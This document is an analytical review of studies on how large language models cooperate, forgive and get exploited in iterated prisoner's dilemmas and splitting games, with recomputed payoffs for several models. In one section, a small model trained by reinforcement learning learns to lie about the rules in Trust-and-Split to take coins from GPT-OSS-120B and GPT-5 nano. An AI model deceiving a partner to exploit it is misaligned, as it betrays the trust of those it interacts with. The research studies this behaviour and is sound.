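In most experiments, researchers watch a model play particular games, so they learn only how it responds to the situations that come up. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead asked models for their move in every situation. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

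The prompt used by Pal and colleagues gave the standard payoffs, called the moves L and R, and described an interaction "over several rounds" without mentioning a prisoner's dilemma. It then either announced the first round or gave both players' moves and points from the previous round. The model had to answer with a single letter. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times for its first move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes. Together, the shares of cooperative answers in these five cases gave a complete memory-one strategy for each model.

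The same models' matches against each other showed much less about forgiveness. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated in every round of every match, so none had a defection to forgive.

The table shows the recovered strategies. The last column is a new calculation of what an opponent that always defects would earn against each strategy in a very long game.

| Model | Strategy | Closest known strategy | Constant defector's points per round |
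|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1; (1, 0, 1, 1) | Forgiver | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82; (1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | Win-stay lose-shift | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1; (1, 0, 0, 0) | Grim trigger | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1; (1, 0, 0.54, 1) | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1; (1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | Generous tit-for-tat | 2.72 |

Only Llama ever cooperated right after a betrayal, in 13 of 50 answers. But Claude and GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection, which is enough for a constant defector to earn as much as a steady cooperator. The formulas above assume that an agent forgives equally often after a betrayal and after mutual defection, so they can't be applied directly to these models.

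Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues named the strategy Forgiver, which defects once after a betrayal, then tries to restore cooperation even if the opponent has defected again. In their simulations of a game in which players take turns moving, Forgiver often came to dominate a stable mix of cooperative strategies, though it wasn't stable by itself. Forgiver lost points in the short term by forgiving, but could earn more later if cooperation resumed.

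### Two recovered strategies against fixed schedules

Pal and colleagues did not report matches against the schedules below, but the recovered strategies determine the scores.

Against a constant defector, Claude's Forgiver cooperates in the first round and earns nothing. It then retaliates, so both players earn 1 point. Since it always cooperates after mutual defection, it cooperates again in the third round, and the cycle repeats. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points per round, while Claude earns 0, 1, 0, 1, an average of 0.5.

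An opponent that repeats "defect, defect, cooperate" does just as well. Claude cooperates in the first round, retaliates in the second, and cooperates again in the third, when the opponent also cooperates. The opponent earns 5, 1 and 3 points in each cycle, again an average of 3, while Claude earns 0, 1 and 3, an average of 1.33.

Alternating between cooperation and defection works less well because Claude always retaliates in a round when the opponent cooperates. The players take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points.

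Llama's strategy involves chance, so its scores are long-run averages. Let c be the share of rounds in which it cooperates with a constant defector. It cooperates after 26% of betrayals and 56% of mutual defections, so

c = 0.26c + 0.56(1 − c)

This gives c = 0.43. The defector earns 1 + 4c, or about 2.72 points a round, and Llama earns 0.57. Against an alternator, Llama cooperates in about 99% of the rounds in which the opponent defects and about 26% of the rounds in which it cooperates. The alternator earns about 2.87 points a round.

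| Opponent's schedule | Claude earns | Opponent earns against Claude | Llama earns | Opponent earns against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Defects every fourth round | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.93 |
| Alternates | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 2.87 |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 2.82 |
| Always defects | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.57 | 2.72 |

None of these schedules earns more than steady cooperation against either strategy, but the margin is small for Llama. With only 50 answers, its rate of forgiveness after a betrayal could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.40. At 0.40, an alternator would earn about 3.08 points a round, more than it would by cooperating steadily.

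### Limiting a loss and deterring an opponent

Protecting one's own score against a schedule is different from deterring an opponent from choosing it. An agent does best against a fixed schedule by defecting in every round, which would earn it 1 point a round against a constant defector, 3 against an alternator, and 4 against an opponent that defects every fourth round. Both Claude and Llama do badly by this measure. Claude earns 0.5 points a round against a constant defector, half of what it could get.

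Deterrence depends on how much defecting lowers the opponent's own score. If an opponent switches from steady cooperation to alternating between cooperation and defection, both its score and Claude's fall from 3 to 2.5 points a round. A self-interested opponent who can predict this has a reason to keep cooperating. If the opponent switches to constant defection, Claude loses 2.5 points a round and the opponent loses nothing, so Claude offers no deterrent. Llama loses almost as much, but the constant defector also loses about 0.28 points a round against it.

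GPT-4o's grim trigger limits the loss and deters the opponent, since a constant defector soon earns only 1 point a round. But it never restores cooperation, so an accidental defection would do as much damage as a deliberate one.

Deterrence also requires an opponent that can anticipate or learn the agent's response and adjust to it. Scripted defectors don't adjust, so experiments with them can show how much a model loses but not whether it deters defection. To find that out, researchers have to analyse the model's strategy or test it against an opponent that adapts.

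Forgiver's success in tournaments is weak evidence that it can withstand repeated defection, because it rarely faced any. Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments among strategies recovered under different conditions, and Claude's won 12. But the competing strategies nearly always continued mutual cooperation once they had established it.

### Stable only in endless games

Pal and colleagues call a strategy a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. If it also cooperates fully with its copy, they call it a partner. To test a memory-one strategy, they compared its score against itself with the score that each of the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies earns against it. If none of the 32 scores higher, no other strategy can.

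In games that never end, all five recovered strategies were partners. When the game had a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remained Nash equilibria.

Against Claude's strategy, a constant defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3 per round in an endless game, the same as cooperation. But any chance that the game will stop after a given round makes earlier rounds more likely to be played than later ones. Since each pair of rounds begins with the 5, the high payoffs then count for slightly more than the low ones, and defection earns more than cooperation.

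| Chance of stopping after each round | Expected total from steady cooperation | Expected total from always defecting against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 301.0 |
| 10% | 30 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 15 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 6 | 7.3 |

The defector gains only about one point over the whole game, even when the game lasts 100 rounds on average, but Claude's expected total falls from 300 points to about 50. The loss of equilibrium status is therefore a poor measure of how much defection can harm Claude.

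### When the game or the payoffs change

Pal and colleagues then told the models how likely the game was to stop after each round, using the four probabilities in the table. In theory, players should forgive less when the game is likely to end sooner.

Claude's strategy didn't change, even when games would last only two rounds on average. Among a million random memory-one opponents, the share that scored more against Claude than Claude scored against itself rose from 2% when each round had a 1% chance of being the last to 100% when that chance was 50%. GPT-5 did adjust to shorter games, with its cooperation falling from 100% to 64% after mutual defection and from 86% to 18% after it had exploited its partner.

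Llama switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned any chance of the game stopping, even 1%. It had cooperated after 26% of betrayals in the original experiment, but never did once the prompt included this sentence. A 1% chance barely changes the incentives, so the added sentence itself probably caused the change. Llama also cooperated in all 50 trials of a one-round game in which Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected, so its cooperation evidently didn't depend on expecting future rewards. One-sentence instructions about how to play also changed the models' strategies considerably.

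In another series of tests, the researchers raised the reward for defecting. A player scored 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting against a cooperator, and x for mutual defection. The researchers tried every whole number from 0 to 10 for x.

Claude played Forgiver for every value of x below 10. A constant defector would alternate between 10 + x and x points against this strategy, an average of 5 + x. This exceeds the 10 points from cooperation when x is above 5, the same threshold at which Pal and colleagues found that Claude's strategy stopped being an equilibrium in endless games. At x = 8, the defector would average 13 points a round and Claude 4.

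Llama's forgiveness after a betrayal rose and fell with no clear pattern as x increased. With these payoffs, an agent that forgives at a constant rate becomes exploitable when that rate exceeds 1 − x/10, so the limit falls as defection becomes more rewarding. At x = 5, Llama forgave 10% of betrayals, below the limit of 50%. At x = 8, it forgave 44%, more than twice the limit of 20%. At that rate, a constant defector would earn about 13.1 points a round, and Llama about 3.9.

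Both models were therefore too forgiving, by the second meaning of excess, when the payoff for defecting was high enough. Claude never cooperated immediately after a betrayal and was exploitable only because it cooperated after mutual defection.

### Remembering two rounds

Pal and colleagues also gave the models the outcomes of the last two rounds, with the standard payoffs. Claude became stricter, waiting for two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again with a constant defector. This would lower the defector's average from 3 points a round to 2.33.

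Llama became much easier to exploit. When a betrayal followed mutual cooperation, Llama cooperated again 76% of the time, far above the limit of 1/3. It stopped cooperating only after two betrayals in a row, and resumed after a single round of mutual defection. An alternator would average about 3.71 points a round against this strategy, leaving Llama with 1.69. A constant defector would average 3.67 and leave Llama with 0.33.

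Pal and colleagues describe Llama 3.3 as excessively cooperative, especially in this test. Fontana and colleagues had found the earlier Llama 3 uncooperative toward any opponent that sometimes defected. The model versions, prompts and amounts of history all differed between the two experiments, so the contrast can't be attributed to the newer version alone. Within Pal and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 was slightly too strict for an opponent to gain by alternating, but it became far too forgiving when the prompt included one more round of history.

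## Tournaments against alternating defectors and other fixed strategies

In theory, an opponent that defects every second round profits from an agent that forgives more than one in three defections. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered such an opponent in tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It usually died out, but mainly because of the other programs it played. Only Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, forgave often enough that alternating would have been profitable.

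### Seven tournaments

Each of the first six tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten programs and two language models. Every player met every other in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Four of the programs were tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and a generous tit-for-tat that forgave 10% of defections. The others were:

- the alternator, which cooperates in the first round, defects in the second, and so on;
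- a random player, which cooperates half the time;
- suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent;
- gradual, which answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice;
- prober, which defects in the second round and keeps defecting if the opponent retaliates, but otherwise plays tit-for-tat;
- a Bayesian program, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply.

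GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played two tournaments, one with a 10% chance of each match ending after every round and one with a 25% chance. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played four, with chances of 10%, 25%, 75%, and 10% again with a random player added in every phase. The seventh tournament, the "LLM Showdown", also used 10% and began with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player. All five language models were small, and others have since surpassed them.

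Matches stopped after 30 rounds at the latest. They averaged between nine and ten rounds when the chance of ending after each round was 10%, about four at 25% and 1.3 at 75%. Even at 10%, an alternator therefore defected only a few times per match on average. The prompt included the payoffs, the chance of ending, the aim of maximising the total score and up to 20 past moves. The models were asked to give a reason before each decision, and they made 31,949 decisions in total.

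### How high scorers multiplied

A tournament had five phases. After each one, the researchers changed the number of copies of every strategy according to its average score per move:

new copies = current copies × (strategy's score ÷ mean score of all strategies)²

They rounded the result to a whole number. If the total was then too high, they removed copies of the lowest scorer, and if it was too low, they added copies of the highest scorer.

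Rounding made the populations slow to change. If a strategy with two copies scored 10% above the mean, it would get 2 × 1.1² = 2.42 copies, which rounds to two. It had to score about 12% above the mean to gain a copy, or about 13% below to lose one.

In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an "equilibrium sweet spot", but the rounding would produce the same result whenever all the scores were fairly close. They also write that OpenAI's older model declined at 25%, although their population table shows two copies of it in every phase. Because they ran each tournament only once, small differences in the final numbers may be due to chance.

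The models mostly scored near the middle. GPT-4o mini ranked between sixth and eighth of the 12 strategies in its four mixed tournaments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked between fourth and seventh.

### Cooperation after being exploited

The researchers calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table gives the rates for the newer models after a betrayal.

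| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 75% chance of ending | 16.7% | 0% | – |
| 10%, random player added each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
| LLM Showdown (10%) | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in the showdown as in the first 10% tournament. The payoffs, the chance of ending and the prompt were the same, but the opponents were different. Most players in the showdown were language models that cooperated in more than 90% of rounds, so forgiving a betrayal was more likely to restore cooperation. Each forgiveness rate pools all of a model's opponents, and the models could see more than the last round, so the rate describes a model against a particular group of opponents and may not carry over to another.

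### What happened to the alternator

The alternator took part in six tournaments. It died out in all three where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and in the one with a 75% chance, where most matches ended before it could defect. Both copies of the alternator survived in the two tournaments with a 25% chance, where hardly anything changed.

These results are weak evidence of how the models treated the alternator. Each alternator began with 23 opponents, only four of them language models, and some of the programs punish alternation severely. After an alternator's first defection, for example, grim trigger holds it to an average of half a point a round. Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report the alternator's scores against the models.

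The table shows estimates of what an alternator and a steady cooperator would each earn per round in a long match if a model always followed its average measured response rates. These estimates were calculated for this report.

| Model and tournament | Cooperates after being betrayed | Cooperates after betraying | Alternator earns | Steady cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 1.12 | 2.89 |
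| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 1.49 | 2.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, showdown | 9.1% | 15.9% | 1.24 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o mini, showdown | 47.3% | 32.3% | 2.09 | 2.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, showdown | 62.6% | 64.7% | 3.08 | 2.94 |

Alternating would lose points against GPT-4o mini even at its showdown rate of 47.3%, which is well above one in three. The one-in-three limit applies to agents that always cooperate after their opponent cooperates, which GPT-4o mini didn't do. Once it had defected against a cooperating opponent, it usually defected again, and an alternator would lose more points from this than it would gain from the forgiveness.

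Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation much more readily. An alternator playing against it would earn about 0.14 points more per round than a steady cooperator, and a constant defector would earn almost as much as the alternator. By this estimate, its forgiveness was excessive in the sense that defectors would earn slightly more than cooperators. But no alternator played in the showdown, and Claude might have responded differently to a regular pattern.

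### Why OpenAI's model died out

OpenAI's models died out in only one tournament, where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models' cooperativeness "catastrophic in hostile environments". In that tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from two copies to 16. Suspicious tit-for-tat held the other eight places at the end.

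GPT-4o mini's mistake was to cooperate in the first round with opponents it would probably never face again. Forgiveness had almost no part in its elimination, because three quarters of matches ended after that round, before either player could forgive or retaliate. Only the two strategies that opened with a defection survived. Tit-for-tat, which never cooperates right after an opponent's defection, disappeared in the same phase as GPT-4o mini, and gradual and prober disappeared a phase earlier. When another round followed a betrayal, GPT-4o mini retaliated five times and, judging by its reported rate, forgave once.

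The two models' average scores in this tournament were close, at 2.21 points a move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini was out of the tournament before the last two phases, so only Gemini's average includes them. In those phases, nearly every opponent defected and a round was worth about 1 point.

### How the most forgiving model did better than OpenAI's

Claude 3 Haiku forgave most often in the showdown, yet it finished ahead of GPT-4o mini, with five copies to three. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six each. Claude and GPT-4o mini cooperated almost equally often, in 95.8% and 95.7% of moves, so Claude's advantage over GPT-4o mini probably came from how it behaved after a defection.

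Claude was more likely than GPT-4o mini to cooperate after being betrayed, after betraying its opponent (65% against 32%) and after mutual defection (40% against 16%). Cooperating in these situations helps to end a run of defections. If two copies of Claude followed these rates, they would return to mutual cooperation about 2.8 rounds after a betrayal, on average. Two copies of GPT-4o mini would need about 12 rounds, which is longer than the average match. Each player scores 2 points less in a round of mutual defection than in a round of mutual cooperation, so recovering quickly can gain more points than forgiving loses.

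Forgiveness works only if few opponents exploit it. A random player doesn't respond to forgiveness, and the first phase had four of them. Claude was the only language model that failed to gain a copy after that phase. By the second phase, only one random player remained. Claude overtook GPT-4o mini after the third phase, when it rose from four copies to five and GPT-4o mini fell from five to three. This sequence fits the explanation, but GPT-4o mini's fall may exaggerate the difference in scores, because the rule takes surplus copies from the lowest-scoring strategy.

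### Recognising a pattern and acting on it

The written reasons include one clear case of a model recognising the alternator. In a 10% tournament, Gemini listed its opponent's moves as C, D, C, D, C, D, C and predicted a defection next. It noted that the pattern had continued through five rounds in which Gemini itself had defected, and then defected again.

Defecting was the best move, and Gemini's observation about the five rounds mattered most because it suggested that cooperating wouldn't change the opponent's play. Gemini also argued that defecting would earn more whatever the opponent did next, but that is true of any single round against any opponent, so the argument didn't depend on spotting the pattern.

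An OpenAI model playing against the random player reasoned less consistently. It described its opponent as alternating, then counted two cooperative moves and eight defections in the last ten rounds. It predicted more defection but decided to cooperate to see whether the opponent would do the same. In another match, an OpenAI model's stated reason for cooperating was that both players had cooperated in every round, but the opponent had just defected. A forgiveness rate counts that move as forgiveness, even though the model had misread the record.

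The researchers had two language models classify a tenth of the agents' written reasons, and about three quarters of those discussed the opponent. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their reasoning discussed the opponent and never when it didn't. Gemini's corresponding rates were 97% and 85%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for Payne and Alloui-Cros's claim that the reasoning determines the move. OpenAI's figure of zero comes from only about 23 cases, and one of the two classifiers counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves as modelling the opponent. The classification therefore can't distinguish a model that inferred its opponent's strategy from one that only reacted to the last defection.

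Recognising an opponent's strategy may not be enough for a model to respond well to it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three openly available models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In some of their games, the models had two options and repeatedly faced an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. Simple statistical models trained on each language model's internal activity estimated the opponent's strategy more accurately than the language model did when asked. Across all the games studied, the best reply to these internal estimates would have raised the models' payoffs about 95% of the time, but putting the estimates in the prompt did not reliably raise payoffs. The games used random payoffs rather than those of a prisoner's dilemma, so the results do not measure forgiveness, but they do show models failing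 to use what they had inferred.

### Opponents that change strategy

Singh and colleagues used many more opponents, 240 strategies from Axelrod's tournament and later research, and played each pairing 20 times. They report that the models did as well as the best of these strategies or better, based partly on how many matches the models won. Wins are a poor measure of success in this game. For example, tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournament on total points.

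The paper describes the models as generous but doesn't name them or give their forgiveness rates. Its table of rates for the classical strategies wrongly lists suspicious tit-for-tat as forgiving every defection and never retaliating, when the strategy retaliates every time.

In another experiment, the opponent changed strategy mid-game. When it switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The recovery doesn't fit Singh and colleagues' interpretation that the models were gradually learning that defection had become the best response, because a model learning this would cooperate less and less. If the opponent was still defecting, the recovery was forgiveness that only lowered the models' scores.

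The paper contradicts itself on whether models or people adapt faster. In the abstract, the models rival or surpass people. In the introduction they adapt more slowly, and the list of contributions calls them worse than people at adapting. The results table favours the models:

| Opponent | Player | Rounds to adapt | Cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | People | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |
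| Fixed strategy | Model | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| Switches once | People | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Switches once | Model | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

The conclusion that people maintained higher cooperation in the long run also conflicts with this table, in which the model cooperated more than people did against both kinds of opponent. The average payoff of 4.25 points a round is puzzling too, because at the standard payoffs a player that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37. A checklist attached to the paper states that the research used no human subjects, although ten people took part. With these inconsistencies and so few participants, the comparison can't support a conclusion either way.

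### Few later tests of periodic defection

Very few later experiments have tested language models against an opponent that defects on a schedule. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models against 13 fixed strategies in cooperation games, including gradual and generous tit-for-tat but no alternator. It did use an alternating opponent in coordination games such as the Battle of the Sexes. The leading Anthropic and Google models forgave fewer than one defection in ten, so an alternator would probably have gained little from them.

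*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a small Claude model from Anthropic, in ten-round dilemmas against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote complete strategies as code instead of choosing each move. Many of these programs could detect simple repeating patterns up to a fixed length, which suggests that the models expected opponents with such patterns when they planned ahead.

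Rock-paper-scissors provides more direct evidence on patterns. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models played two programs that each chose moves by a simple rule based on whether the program had just won or lost. The models beat one program by a wider margin than people did. Against the other, people won about 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about 6.4 more than they won. Only Claude 3.7 won more rounds than it lost.

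Newer models did better in a larger experiment. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable patterns. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had played the same programs. But rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so there is no cooperation to restore and no reason to forgive. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same models might recognise an alternating defector and still cooperate with it in the hope that it would stop defecting.

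## A cooperative model against opponents trained to exploit it

Scheduled defectors follow a plan chosen in advance, but an opponent can also learn by trial and error what a particular partner will tolerate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025, revised in November 2026), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained small language models to maximise their own scores. One of them learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, by claiming more than its share and making false statements about the rules.

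### Three games

Each game lasted ten rounds.

| Game | Choice in each round | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | A or B, with the standard payoffs | Choose A | Choose B |
| Split No-Comm | How many of ten hats, ten books and ten balls to claim | Leave each kind of item to the player who values it more | Claim everything |
| Trust-and-Split | What to tell the other player, then how many of ten coins to claim | Be honest and leave the coins to the player who values them more | Claim all ten coins, and lie if it helps |

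In Split No-Comm, each item has a random value from 1 to 20 for each player, and both players see all the values. They can't communicate. If together they claim more items than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims.

In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand, called the upper hand, values the coins more. Neither player can tell who that is without learning the other's hand, so they have to talk first.

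### Training models for their own scores

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and the moves that led to higher rewards become more likely. Each model's reward was its own points relative to the average from other games with the same starting conditions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained against copies of themselves.

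This training made the models greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they at first scored higher than constant mutual defection would, then drifted towards defection. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models became greedy straight away. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models still described their hands honestly, but each then claimed all ten coins.

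### How a small model exploited a larger one

To test whether a model with fixed parameters could withstand such an opponent, Piche and colleagues trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B. They set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort, so it did little thinking before answering. Training took about 56 hours on one graphics processor.

The exploitation occurred in Trust-and-Split, where the trained model sometimes misstated which hand beats which and used the false claim to demand the coins. In one published conversation, GPT-OSS-120B accepted both the claim and the proposed division. Its reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was deceiving it.

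In a similar experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 against GPT-5 nano, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 150 training steps it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. It used the same kind of lie, for example that scissors beats rock. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

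The reproduced conversation suggests credulity at least as much as forgiveness. A model that gives up coins because it believes a false claim may think it is cooperating fairly, whereas a forgiving model recognises a betrayal and cooperates anyway. Both give up coins, so the game's result alone can't distinguish them.

### More than constant greed?

The trained model's behaviour, as described, doesn't depend on timing, unlike scheduled defection. It combines greedy claims, which a simple script could make, with false statements suited to a partner that believes them.

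A worked example shows how much the lies could add. Suppose each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the upper hand and 1 point to the other, as items could be in an earlier version of Split No-Comm. Suppose also that each player has the upper hand half the time, and that the game divides the coins in proportion when the claims exceed ten. The average points per round are then:

| First player | Second player | First player earns | Second player earns |
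|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 50 | 50 |
| Always claims ten | Always claims ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always claims ten, but is honest about its hand | Cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
| Always claims ten, and the other believes its lies | Cooperates | 55 | 0 |

If the first player is greedy but doesn't lie, it gains only 2.5 points a round over mutual cooperation. Greed helps it only when it has the lower hand, because both players then claim ten coins and receive five each, which are worth 5 points to the first player and 50 to its partner. If the first player also lies and convinces its partner that it has the upper hand, it receives all ten coins. It then gains only 5 more points in that round, while its partner loses 50.

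The second player loses much more by believing the lies than by failing to retaliate. It earns 25 points a round instead of 27.5 if it never retaliates against an honest but greedy opponent, and nothing if it believes the lies.

The same values also determine how forgiving a partner must be for greed to be worthwhile. Suppose the partner forgives a greedy claim with probability q, and otherwise claims all ten coins in the next round. A single greedy claim with the lower hand gains 5 points. If the partner retaliates, the greedy player loses 50 points if it has the upper hand in the next round and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 25(1 − q). Greed raises its expected score only if q is above 0.8, compared with 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma. If it lies successfully, it gains 10 points and the threshold falls to 0.6.

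On these assumptions, an honest player would gain from being greedy in Trust-and-Split only if its partner were extremely forgiving, and lying would make exploitation easier. Testing GPT-OSS-120B against a scripted player that always claimed ten coins and told the truth could show how much of the model's loss came from forgiveness alone.

The widening gap in rewards doesn't by itself show that GPT-OSS-120B was forgiving enough to make defection worthwhile, because the trained model could have outscored its partner and still earned less than it would have by cooperating. But training optimized the model's own reward, not its lead over its partner, which suggests that greed earned more than the alternatives it tried.

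### Training a model to reciprocate

To produce models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method introduced by Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An advantage measures how much better a player does after a move than it would usually do. Ordinary training strengthens moves that have a positive advantage for the model itself. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage:

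credit for a move = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Here A is the model's own advantage, B is its partner's, t is the current round, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ gives less weight to earlier rounds. If the interaction has gone well for the model so far, the sum in brackets is positive and the term rewards moves that benefit the partner. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and the term rewards moves that harm the partner.

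In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose a betrayal in the previous round gave the model an advantage of −1, and no earlier round matters. A move that lowers the partner's advantage by 1 then receives about 0.4 of extra credit, and a move that raises it by 1 loses the same amount. If the previous round gave the model a positive advantage, the signs reverse. The training directly rewards reciprocity. If β is too high, though, a model may make its own advantages negative to increase the extra term.

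The trained models learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In one game, a model retaliated in round 3 after its partner defected, then cooperated in rounds 4 and 5 once the partner had returned to cooperation. Against a constant defector, such a model is exploited only in the first round. Over ten rounds it would earn 9 points and the defector 14, whereas two players who always cooperated would earn 30 each.

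The models behaved similarly in the splitting games. In one game of Split No-Comm, the model answered a defection in round 2 by defecting in rounds 3 and 4, then cooperated again. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models trained on this game came closer to grim trigger, and a single defection could end cooperation for good. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always defected against greedy ones.

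Training didn't always succeed. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in constant defection, and two of the Split No-Comm runs stayed at the reward level of constant defection. One prisoner's dilemma run was unstable. In the failed runs, the models' language eventually deteriorated and they often stopped following the required answer format.

The researchers also tested whether the extra term was necessary. The models played some of their training games against stored earlier versions of their partners, and this variety alone might have produced cooperation. It did not do so when β was set to zero. For each game, the researchers also wrote an instruction to play tit-for-tat, and using it instead of retraining would take less compute.

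### An opponent trained against the reciprocating model

Piche and colleagues then froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained an opponent to maximise its own reward against it, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The opponent failed to exploit the model and learned to cooperate. The model plays much like tit-for-tat, so cooperating with it earns more than persistent greed.

Unlike a scripted defector, this opponent could stop acting greedily when greed no longer increased its reward, so the result is evidence of deterrence. The exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B is also more informative, because training an opponent for its own reward doesn't inevitably make it greedy. The outcome depends on how its partner responds.

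But the result doesn't rule out every profitable defection. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 32 points instead of 30, because tit-for-tat has no later round in which to retaliate. An opponent trained on many ten-round games could learn when the last round comes, even if the prompt doesn't give the length.

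### Steering an opponent that is still learning

GPT-OSS-120B's parameters stayed fixed while its opponent learned. When both players learn, one can also influence what the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested this with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2026, first released in October 2025).

In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of the standard 5, and each game lasted 20 rounds. An ordinary learner saw only the previous round's moves, and training updated it after each game to raise its score in that game. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred in earlier games. Training updated it only after a series of games and rewarded its total score over the series, so it could benefit from changing how its opponent learned.

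The table shows the average points per round after training.

| First player | Second player | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learner with a count of earlier outcomes in the same game | Ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper | Ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper, with the payoffs laid out as a table in the prompt | Ordinary learner | 3.50 | 0.53 |

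Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. The shaper defected almost all the time but led its opponent to cooperate in nearly every round. The opponent could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but earned a tenth of that. The second row shows that extra information about the current game wasn't enough to produce this result.

During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. When the opponent began training with a stronger tendency to cooperate, the shaper withdrew its cooperation faster. The shaper adjusted how much it exploited the opponent as the opponent's habits changed, rather than exploiting it at a constant rate.

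With the same method, both players learned to cooperate when Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 points. The shaper averaged 5.88 points and its opponent 2.86.

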